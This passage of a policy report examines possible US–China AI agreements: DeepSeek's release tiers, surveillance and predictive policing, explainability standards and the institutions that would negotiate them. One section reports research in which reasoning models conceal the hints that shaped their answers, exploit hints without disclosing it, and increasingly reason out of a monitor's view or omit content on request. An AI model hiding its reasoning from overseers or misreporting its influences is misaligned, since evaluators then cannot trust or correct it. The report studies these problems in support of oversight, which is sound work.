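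DeepSeek's December policy suggests that a Chinese company may accept some limits if it sets them itself. The company will approve online services and open weights separately, so a model that is safe enough to offer online may not be safe enough to download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. It will test every model it plans to release openly without the server-side guardrails. Liu describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each area of risk:

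- L1 models are less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can release their weights once they pass its ordinary safety tests.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but remain behind the frontier models that other companies keep on their servers. They need further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed those frontier models. DeepSeek will release their weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines, and the committee must approve.

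The policy leaves enforcement to DeepSeek, whose committee draws its members from the company's own teams and invites outside experts when necessary. The lowest tier, L1, also depends on what competitors have released. If another company released a model better at hacking, DeepSeek could put its own next model in L1 even if that model was more dangerous than anything DeepSeek had released before. Experts from the two countries could instead discuss a fixed threshold, such as whether a model without guardrails can carry out a complete attack on a live network. They could agree on the wording as a protocol, and each country could run the sensitive tests itself.

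## Could they agree limits on surveillance and predictive policing?

American and Chinese negotiators have hardly discussed surveillance, apart from the vague American complaint in Geneva about the misuse of AI. Unofficial talks have barely covered it either. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between 2022 and early 2024, two of them specifically on frontier safety. None of the four next steps they recommend concerns surveillance or policing.

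The UN General Assembly resolution that China co-sponsored in 2024 is a partial exception. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". But it doesn't name any such system, so a government can support it while insisting that its own systems comply.

Human rights diplomacy has dealt with Chinese surveillance more directly but has not led to negotiations. The two governments' human rights dialogue lapsed after a meeting in August 2015. In October 2022, the United States and its allies asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang, a region in western China. The council voted 19 to 17 against holding the debate.

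### The Xinjiang platform and newer Chinese systems

The best-documented Chinese system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in Xinjiang have used to pick out people for investigation. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a German security company reverse-engineered the phone app that connected officers to the platform. The app prompted officers to record personal details, including blood type and car colour. It listed 36 "person types" for special attention and classed 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. The platform also flagged people for investigation if they used an unusual amount of electricity or had stayed abroad "for too long".

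Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as requiring an officer to investigate when someone drove a car registered to another person. Human Rights Watch could not log in or examine the central system, so it didn't know whether more advanced analysis lay behind these rules.

For the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) used leaked records and interviews with former officials. Administrators often graded people on a 100-point scale and took off points for growing a beard, being 15 to 55 years old or simply being Uyghur. In one week of 2017, a surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them.

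Some of the flags were errors. Leaked emails show engineers at Landasoft, which supplied software for the platform, rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people classed as high-risk could go free. Other flags were factually correct. In 2018 the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist, because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan, and police sent her to a camp.

The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime, respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. Human Rights Watch did find that most of the behaviour the app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. But lowering a person's score because they are Uyghur contradicts the government's claim that it does not target any ethnic group.

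Police elsewhere in China have begun to add large language models to their systems. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek's models, often to predict risks and dispatch officers. One county bureau in Gansu province said its system analysed suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. These announcements do not show that the predictions are accurate, and Ryan and colleagues describe such uses as still at a fairly early stage.

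Predictive software also affects what happens after an arrest. Shanghai's "206 System", which links the police, prosecutors and courts, assesses how dangerous a suspect is and advises officials on whether to detain them. Two academics who had inside access found that it weighed more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, so it could rate a poor defendant as more dangerous than a rich one accused of the same theft.

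Evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese police are still buying such tools. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 procurement records on digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The records show what agencies wanted to buy, but not how well it works. Some sellers' claims also deserve scepticism. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June promoted cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation".

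### Prediction in American policing

American police have tried to predict where crime will happen and who will be involved in it. The best-known programs of each kind have closed, but researchers and journalists tested them more openly than anyone has tested a Chinese system.

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that used past crime reports to mark places where a particular type of crime was likely during a police shift. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported that type of crime in that place during the shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5 percent, were correct. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

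Victims in the United States report fewer than half of crimes to the police, so the software may have done somewhat better than these numbers show. But even twice as many correct predictions would leave its success rate below one percent. The software made about 80 predictions a day, and the city never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day during the period, so most of the predictions were bound to be wrong.

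The test measured the forecasts' accuracy, not their effect on crime, because Plainfield's police said they never used the software to direct patrols. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

In a 2013 pilot, Chicago's police put 426 people they predicted would be involved in shootings on a Strategic Subjects List. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The first version of the model behind the list counted how many murder victims a person had been arrested with, and how many had been arrested with that person's fellow arrestees.

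The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group. They took 17,754 people who had similar links to murder victims but were not on the list, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrest record and other ways. This can't remove every hidden difference between the groups, but it is much better than comparing listed people with ordinary residents.

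Being on the list made no clear difference to a person's chance of being shot or murdered. Saunders and colleagues also found no effect on the number of murders in the city, which was already falling. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, but this is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that after shootings, officers looked for suspects on the list, which was meant to prevent violence.

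The model did find people in unusual danger. Those on the list were 233 times as likely as the average Chicago resident to become murder victims. Still, only three of the city's 405 murder victims in the year after the list appeared were on it. According to its developers, a later version did much better, with 29 percent of its top 400 people involved in gun violence over 18 months.

Chicago shut the program down on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for it, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The office called the scores unreliable and said the department had not trained its officers properly. By then the databases held information on more than 300,000 people, according to the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group that had opposed them.

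The most contested American system in 2026 is ELITE, a tool that the data company Palantir developed for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ELITE can map possible deportation targets, compile a file on each person and give a confidence score for the person's current address (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026, *From Records to Raids*). ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas, where the agency believes many such people live.

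ELITE can cause harm similar to that of predictive policing, though it does not forecast crime and so doesn't strictly fit the term. If it gives a high score to an old address, officers may raid the home of a family who moved in last month. ICE also plans to add voter data to ELITE, according to *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026). This would take information people gave to register to vote and use it to help immigration officers find their neighbours.

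### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate tool can flag mostly innocent people when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 1,000,000 residents will commit a serious violent crime in the next year. A tool that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 future offenders and 9,990 people who will not commit such a crime.

| | Future offenders | Everyone else | Total |
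|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tool flags 10,890 people, but only 900 of them, or about 8 percent, are future offenders. The other 9,990 would have done nothing. A salesperson could truthfully say that the tool is right about 99 percent of residents, and a police chief might easily take this to mean that 99 percent of the people it flags are dangerous.

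Catching more offenders would barely improve the accuracy of the tool's flags. Even if it caught all 1,000, about 9 percent of the people it flagged would be future offenders. Reducing the share of innocent people it flags would help much more, but that share would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent for half of the flags to be right.

The harm from a false flag depends on what police do next. Some scholars cited by Saunders and colleagues argue that missing a future offender usually does more harm than wrongly flagging someone. This could be true if a flag leads to an offer of help. In one Chicago district, a police commander and a charity worker visited people on the list to warn them they were in danger and connect them with services. A mistaken visit might embarrass someone, whereas a wrong flag in Xinjiang could mean months in a camp.

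### What the law allows

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers government bodies as well as companies. Police may handle personal information only as far as their legal duties require. Cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs. But the law lets a government body handle people's information without telling them if doing so would interfere with its duties.

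Rules on face recognition that took effect in June 2025 follow the same pattern of limiting companies more than the police. A company generally can't make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work equally well, and nobody may put face recognition cameras in hotel rooms or changing rooms. The cameras are still allowed in streets and stations if public security requires them, and the police largely judge for themselves when it does.

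Better-worded rules would not be enough to restrain China's police. Human Rights Watch concluded that many, and perhaps all, of the practices it documented in Xinjiang already appeared to be illegal under Chinese law. It found that the police ministry answers only to the Communist Party and that China has no independent courts to enforce people's rights against the ministry.

American limits come mainly from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer needs specific grounds for suspicion to stop someone, and a forecast of burglaries on a street gives no specific grounds to suspect a person walking down it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get phone company records that trace a person's movements over several days. The court did not decide whether an agency needs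 a warrant to buy similar data from a commercial broker.

Federal guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. The guidance covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but not national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says these rules don't apply to ELITE because it only produces address data and is not supposed to be a principal basis for such decisions. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues question this because officers have testified about using the tool to choose where to operate.

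Local rules are sometimes stricter. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. These bans do not bind federal officers, so ICE could use ELITE in either city.

Both countries therefore make exceptions for security, but Americans have more ways to find out about abuses and challenge them. Journalists obtained police records through public records requests and used them to test Plainfield's software, and an inspector general published the failings of Chicago's list. But ICE never published a legally required privacy assessment of ELITE and gave new employees access before they had passed background checks, according to Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*.

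### Has UNESCO's text changed anything?

In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which says that AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China was among them, but the United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026, so American officials are unlikely to use the text in negotiations.

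China's conduct since 2021 is a rough test of whether such wording works. If Beijing had treated it as a limit, police bureaus should have become more cautious about tools that collect data on everyone, but many advertised new predictive uses of AI in 2025. Hong Kong announced plans for an AI "City Brain" in 2026, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). On the mainland, systems of that name combine city services such as traffic management with data for the police. The American programs that closed did not close because of the UNESCO text either. Chicago ended its list two years before the text existed, and Plainfield dropped its software because officers hardly used it.

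The UNESCO recommendation is not binding, and it leaves governments room to argue about what counts as mass surveillance. The Xinjiang government describes its cameras and databases as tools against terrorism, so it does not consider them the kind of surveillance UNESCO rejected. A more useful text would ban specific conduct, such as police lowering a person's score because of ethnicity or religion. An outsider with access to the scoring rules could check compliance, but Beijing has given no sign that it would allow such access.

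### Raise surveillance as a matter of rights

ASPI researchers argue in The Strategist commentary *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* that democracies should treat surveillance as part of AI safety. A person held in a camp because of an algorithm has been seriously harmed by AI, even though the system did what its operators wanted. Safety talks that cover only systems escaping human control leave out the harm people deliberately do with systems they control.

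The strongest objection to this approach is that it gives Beijing little reason to agree. China treats criticism of its rule in Xinjiang as interference in its internal affairs, and the 2022 vote shows that many other governments will not press it on the matter. Supporters can reply that governments can act without China's agreement. Human Rights Watch called for sanctions on Xinjiang officials and controls on exports of surveillance technology, and the United States later imposed both. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to 20 government bodies in Xinjiang and eight Chinese companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and iFlyTek, which developed Shanghai's 206 System. In July 2020 the Treasury froze any American assets of Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party's leader in Xinjiang.

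These measures affected American companies' sales more than Chinese policing. Kang found that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, but that Chinese companies built on what had already arrived and replaced some of it. An iFlyTek subsidiary was still maintaining the 206 System in August 2025, according to Ryan and colleagues. The rules also have gaps. An American ban on selling police equipment to China, in place since the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, does not cover general-purpose products, such as servers, that police can also use.

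China can answer American criticism by pointing to surveillance in the United States. The Xinjiang government called the country "a true surveillance state" in its statement to the Associated Press, and the charge is partly fair. American companies supplied much of the technology behind Chinese policing, including IBM software that Landasoft copied for its own product. The American government now uses data gathered for other purposes to find people it wants to deport.

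Ryan and colleagues distinguish democracies from China by intent, arguing that harm in democracies comes from neglect while China designs its systems to cause it. This is too generous to democracies, because Palantir developed ELITE to help ICE find people to deport, and ICE uses it for that purpose. The scale of detention in Xinjiang and the lack of independent courts there distinguish the two countries better. American officials would also be more convincing if they published the missing assessment of ELITE.

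### Keep it out to protect the security talks

Negotiators could instead leave surveillance out, as they have done since Geneva. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network in the other country, officials would need to reach each other within hours. A dispute over Xinjiang would not free anyone from detention, and it could lead Beijing to suspend the channel those officials would use. Governments can still press Beijing on Xinjiang at the United Nations or through sanctions.

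Leaving surveillance out of an agreement has risks, however. An agreement on "AI safety" could help China present itself as a responsible power while its police expand the systems described above. It could also hide a disagreement, because in Chinese policy the phrase covers protecting the state's political stability. Officials who want to keep the subjects apart can reduce these risks by naming each agreement narrowly. For example, they would endorse much less by signing an agreement on "notification of AI incidents" than one on "safe and responsible AI".

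The subjects are also harder to keep apart when both involve the same technology. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused its Claude models. American officials would probably want to discuss such a case as a security incident, and would find it hard to do so without mentioning the operation's purpose.

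### Begin with narrow items

Experts could begin with error testing, human review and exports, because discussing these does not require either government to admit to abuses. Police in both countries have practical reasons to want fewer mistakes, since a force that spends its time questioning the wrong people may miss a real attack. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND report (Mei, 2026), argues that the Communist Party's growing reliance on AI to manage threats to its rule may create new vulnerabilities.

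An error test could use the arithmetic above. Before police use a tool, independent testers would run it on old records with known outcomes and publish how many people it wrongly flags in each ethnic group. Researchers could agree on the method without exchanging police data. The test would need outcomes that do not depend on the tool. If police arrest everyone the tool flags and count each arrest as a correct prediction, the tool will appear almost perfect.

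Critics can fairly object that a more accurate tool may make repression more efficient. Error testing would not have prevented Qabylqai's detention, because the platform's record of her trip to Kazakhstan was accurate. The authorities wronged her by treating a family visit as grounds for detention. Testing is therefore better suited to uses that both countries regard as legitimate, such as matching a traveller's face to a passport, than to systems meant to detect disloyalty.

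Human review can easily become a formality. In Xinjiang, many people reviewed the platform's output. According to Kang, their superiors told them that "computers cannot lie", and officials set quotas for arrests. Qabylqai's boss first assumed that her name was a mistake, then found it on the platform and told her she would end up in the camps. A useful standard would require reviewers to look at evidence from outside the system, let them reject a flag without punishment and record how often they do so. If reviewers approved 10,000 flags in a row, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that anyone was really checking.

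A rule on exports could do the most for people in other countries. China is the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues, and Kang lists Iran and Russia among its customers. Both governments could require companies to disclose sales of predictive or face recognition systems to foreign police, along with the results of any error tests. Beijing might see this as another American attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Washington could answer that the rule would apply equally to American sellers. American companies have done business with Chinese police in the past, so China has its own reason to want disclosure. But the rule would cover only sales abroad, so it would not help people whom Chinese or American authorities watch at home.

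## What could a shared standard of explainability require?

Explainability is less divisive than surveillance. Banks, hospitals and regulators in both countries have reason to want to know why an AI system reached a result. But the Tsinghua definition described earlier does not say who should receive the explanation, so two governments could agree to the same wording and each interpret the duty to explain in whatever way is easiest to meet.

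Suppose a bank's AI model turns down a shop owner's loan application. The bank might owe her notice that an AI model assessed it. She would then know to ask for a person to look at it, but she wouldn't know why she was turned down. The bank might owe her an explanation, for example that her record shows two missed payments. She could then check her statements and reply that one payment was late because of the bank's own error.

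A shared standard might also require the bank to let an outside evaluator inspect the model. The evaluator could run it on 10,000 old applications, changing only the applicant's district, and find that it rejects more people from one part of the city. The shop owner could not discover this from her own case.

### What Chinese and American rules require

| Duty | Main Chinese rule | Main American federal rule |
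|---|---|---|
| Tell people they face an AI system | Online recommendation services must tell their users | Voluntary guidance |
| Explain a decision to the person it affects | A general right, if an automated decision significantly affects someone | A legal duty in lending, but no general right |
| Let an evaluator inspect the system | Some online services must file their algorithms with the internet regulator | Developers can volunteer frontier models for government testing |

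China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover services such as video feeds. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is making recommendations, according to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (2022). They must also publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and operating mechanisms, according to Digital Watch's *China publishes new rules on algorithm recommendations*. If an algorithm significantly affects users' rights and interests, the company must give them an explanation, according to China Briefing's *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*.

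China's Personal Information Protection Law covers loan models. Article 24, translated in Prighter's *Chapter II (Art. 13 - 37)*, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and reject a decision made only by automated means. The shop owner could therefore ask a Chinese bank for its reasons and insist that a person take part in the decision.

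She would have a weaker case if the police had stopped her because of a risk score. Wang points out in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that no national law in China defines automated decisions by government. The privacy law also exempts government bodies from informing people when doing so would interfere with official duties (see the previous section).

The main American guidance comes from NIST. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, its voluntary risk framework recommends that organisations plan for appeals and overrides after they release a system. In 2021 NIST published four principles of explainable AI. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed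 for and only when it has enough confidence in its output. The American glossary's definition of explainability closely resembles the first three principles.

Neither NIST document binds lenders, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from the 1970s, entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, whether or not the lender used AI. The shop owner could therefore demand reasons in either country, which makes lending a promising subject for a first comparison of explanations.

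### Does telling the state serve the public?

China's algorithm registry shows why it matters who receives a disclosure. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, companies must file their algorithms if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and later Chinese rules on generative AI rely on the same filing. A popular video app would have to file, but the bank's loan model probably would not, even though its decisions could matter far more to the shop owner than the order of her videos.

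The registry's scope fits the aims of the rules behind it. Their first article puts socialist values and national security alongside the rights of citizens (AGORA, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) explain in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* that an early draft left administration to the internet regulator alone, but the final version added other agencies. One was the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A filing includes a self-assessment for the regulator as well as a text for publication, so officials learn more than users do.

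Confidential disclosure to a regulator can still protect the public. A bank could show its supervisor how its loan model works without teaching fraudsters how to fool it, and the supervisor has the staff to detect bias against a district. But a regulator may have other aims. An official who knows how a video app ranks posts could order the company to stop promoting dangerous stunts, or to bury complaints about a mayor, and users might notice neither change. Public disclosure lets journalists and courts check the regulator as well as the company.

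A shared standard should specify who receives each disclosure. If it required only "transparency", China could comply with filings that the public never sees, and the United States could comply with reports that companies write about themselves.

### The committee where both countries already sit

Negotiators could build on the work of SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Wael William Diab, an American, chairs it until the end of 2027, and an American body provides its secretariat, according to ISO. Ning Sun of China led one of its working groups, according to a list of officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). By 2025 the committee had 49 full member countries and more than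 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

The committee decided in October 2020 to put an explainability project to a vote, and ISO (2025) published the resulting specification, TS 6254, five years later. It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The Tsinghua definition has no equivalent of "a given human audience". The specification sets separate objectives for developers, evaluators, regulators and "AI subjects", people in the shop owner's position. It also states that experts use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently.

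However, TS 6254 describes methods but does not require anyone to use them. ISO sells it for 204 Swiss francs, so few rejected borrowers will read it. The five-year wait is a more serious problem, because when the committee opened the project, no company had released a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers.

Both governments also treat standards as a contest. In November 2026 China's market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them on foundational subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Siddiqui and colleagues report that the first Trump administration positioned NIST to compete with China in standards bodies. The Biden administration later created exemptions so that American companies could work on standards with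 Chinese companies. Rivalry may slow the committee's work, but it gives both countries a reason to keep attending.

### An explanation can be plausible and false

Suppose the bank's system writes that it rejected the shop owner because of missed payments. An evaluator then changes only the district in her application, and the system approves it. Her district decided the outcome, so the explanation was at best incomplete. She might have spent weeks disputing the missed payments without any chance of getting the loan.

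Researchers use a similar method to test reasoning models. They call a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, faithful if it acknowledges what actually influenced the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tested this on their company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and used six kinds of hint to point to a particular answer. For example, the prompt might mention that the user favoured answer B, or include the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

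Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest. Some training also made the models exploit hints more often, but they disclosed this less than 2 percent of the time. The American and Chinese models both did badly, so neither country could dismiss this as only the other's problem.

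Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for a ByteDance model to 89.9 percent for a newer DeepSeek model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did, which suggests that developers can improve faithfulness.

The numbers also depend on how researchers measure them. When Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rate varied by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

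Using a simple keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. A bank would normally send a customer the final answer, so the shop owner could receive a misleading explanation even if the model's reasoning acknowledged what influenced the decision.

### Can evaluators still rely on written reasoning?

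Written reasoning can be unfaithful and still help evaluators catch misconduct. A model can pick answer B without mentioning the hint that led to it, but it may need to write out a long plan to steal a company's data. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than other models did. In July 2025 a large group of researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, recommended monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025), they warned that the ability to do this could be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

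The evidence from 2026 supports the warning, though in March it was still fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had trouble shaping their reasoning on request, which would make it hard for them to hide a plan. By September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

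OpenAI's researchers also became more pessimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better text prediction and some design changes helped models solve problems without writing anything down. Further training could give them more control over their reasoning. The researchers concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they became more intelligent, although they called both measures imperfect.

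The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December. It calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Its researchers track the properties that make this possible when they test models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

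When models had to solve mathematics problems without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study. The best earlier model had managed only problems estimated at six minutes. A monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning could now miss a substantial piece of work.

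Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, and the study has no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. Written reasoning therefore remains useful for evaluating long tasks, but evaluators can no longer treat the absence of warning signs in it as good evidence that nothing is wrong.

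### Common documentation

The easiest norm to agree on would be a common form describing each AI system. For the loan model, the bank would state the model's purpose, data sources, known limits and how often it wrongly rejects applicants who would have repaid. SC 42 has begun work on describing generative models, so the two governments could ask their experts to build on that.

Independent auditors could check the forms. The committee has published requirements for organisations that audit and certify how companies manage AI. The work would mostly require staff time, but companies would resist revealing trade secrets, and under the Chinese definition of transparency they could withhold anything that might harm national interests.

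A bank could easily complete the form without disclosing much about the model it uses. It could write that the model "considers many factors relevant to credit", which is true of almost any loan model. It could also describe the version it tested in January while using one it updated in June. The form should therefore require claims that an auditor could prove false, such as a version number and the error rate on a named set of applications. Even an accurate form would not explain why the model rejected the shop owner's application.

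### A shared test of faithfulness

A joint faithfulness test is the best candidate to try first because it would measure whether explanations are true, which documentation cannot do. An American and a Chinese institute could run it like the deception test described earlier, sharing the kinds of hint and the scoring but keeping their questions secret until the end.

The test would not cost much. In a single-author study, Young tested 12 models in 41,832 runs using a commercial service. Closed models would be harder to test because some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning. Those companies would have to give evaluators the full text.

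Developers could train a model to recognise standard hints and mention them, or to list every detail of a prompt as a possible influence. Listing every detail would earn a nearly perfect score but make the model's explanations useless. To catch this, evaluators should also count how often a model claims that a hint influenced it when the hint changed nothing.

The institutes would also need to agree on a single grading method. A variation as large as the one Young found could turn a score of 55 into almost 68, which would change a fail into a pass if the pass mark were 60 percent. The norm should apply to the system that makes the decision. Otherwise, a bank could advertise its customer chatbot's excellent score while a different, untested model decided who got loans. If the deciding system produces only a number, evaluators can change one detail of an application at a time, as in the district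 example.

### Keeping reasoning readable

A norm on readable reasoning would do the most to help evaluators detect misaligned models, but it would also require developers to give up the most. They would have to avoid training methods and designs that make written reasoning misleading or unnecessary. DeepSeek accepted a small tradeoff of this kind when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, even though this slightly reduced the model's performance.

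A strict norm would probably demand more of developers over time. If better models naturally need less written reasoning, as the OpenAI study suggests, the norm would sometimes require a developer to give up a more capable model. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, that AI should not become more capable by becoming less scrutable. Few companies would accept this limit unless their rivals did too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of a race into unmonitorability, according to Constantin, and a Chinese laboratory that suspected its American rivals of joining such a race would have little reason to hold back.

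A more realistic norm would require developers to measure the loss and report it before release. One precedent is the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office, as Constantin explains. Developers could track the figures during training, and institutes like AISI could repeat the measurements on the finished model. One simple measure would be the hardest problem a model can solve without writing out its working, which evaluators in either country could check on a downloaded open-weight model.

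If the norm required only "readable" reasoning, a company could satisfy it with fluent sentences that had little to do with how the model reached its answer, or with a summary written afterwards. Evaluators would need the model's original reasoning. Publishing it would let competitors use it for distillation, training their own models on it to copy some of the first model's abilities. Companies would be more likely to agree to the norm if only evaluators in their own country could read the full reasoning and the two governments exchanged only the scores.

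## What blocks the talks, and which obstacles can be removed?

Even a simple exchange of test scores requires an office in each country that understands the tests and has permission to share the results. Neither government clearly has one. Officials could fix this by appointing people who understand the tests and authorizing them to share results. Other obstacles come from conflicting interests, which preparation can't remove. For example, the United States restricts chip exports partly to slow Chinese AI, a goal China does not share.

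### Who should talk to whom?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* compares how the two governments handle frontier models. It identifies five functions that serious talks would need and finds that no single agency in either country performs all five.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | No single body; several institutes, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory |
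| Security | National Security Agency, other cyber agencies | Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Public Security |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | State planning commission, industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign Ministry, Commerce Ministry |
| Access to the leader | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and other senior party officials |

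CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their models, but only voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

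China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several members do. If CAISI proposed that both countries run the same test, the association would have to find a member to run it and a ministry willing to approve sharing the results.

According to Asia Society, China's Foreign Ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Commerce Ministry has more power because it controls some exports, but the planning commission can step in on sensitive cases. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has Trump's backing but only a small staff, and his department doesn't usually work on AI.

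People who studied the Geneva meeting disagree about how much this problem explains its failure. MacCarthy and Schonander describe American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Chris McGuire gives a similar account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, so his account is well informed but not neutral. Asia Society instead blames generalists on both sides, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

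Either way, the remedy is fairly simple. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts from government agencies. A senior official could then approve a test that the experts had just designed. Building agencies that can continue the work will take longer, and Asia Society expects the process to last at least one to two years.

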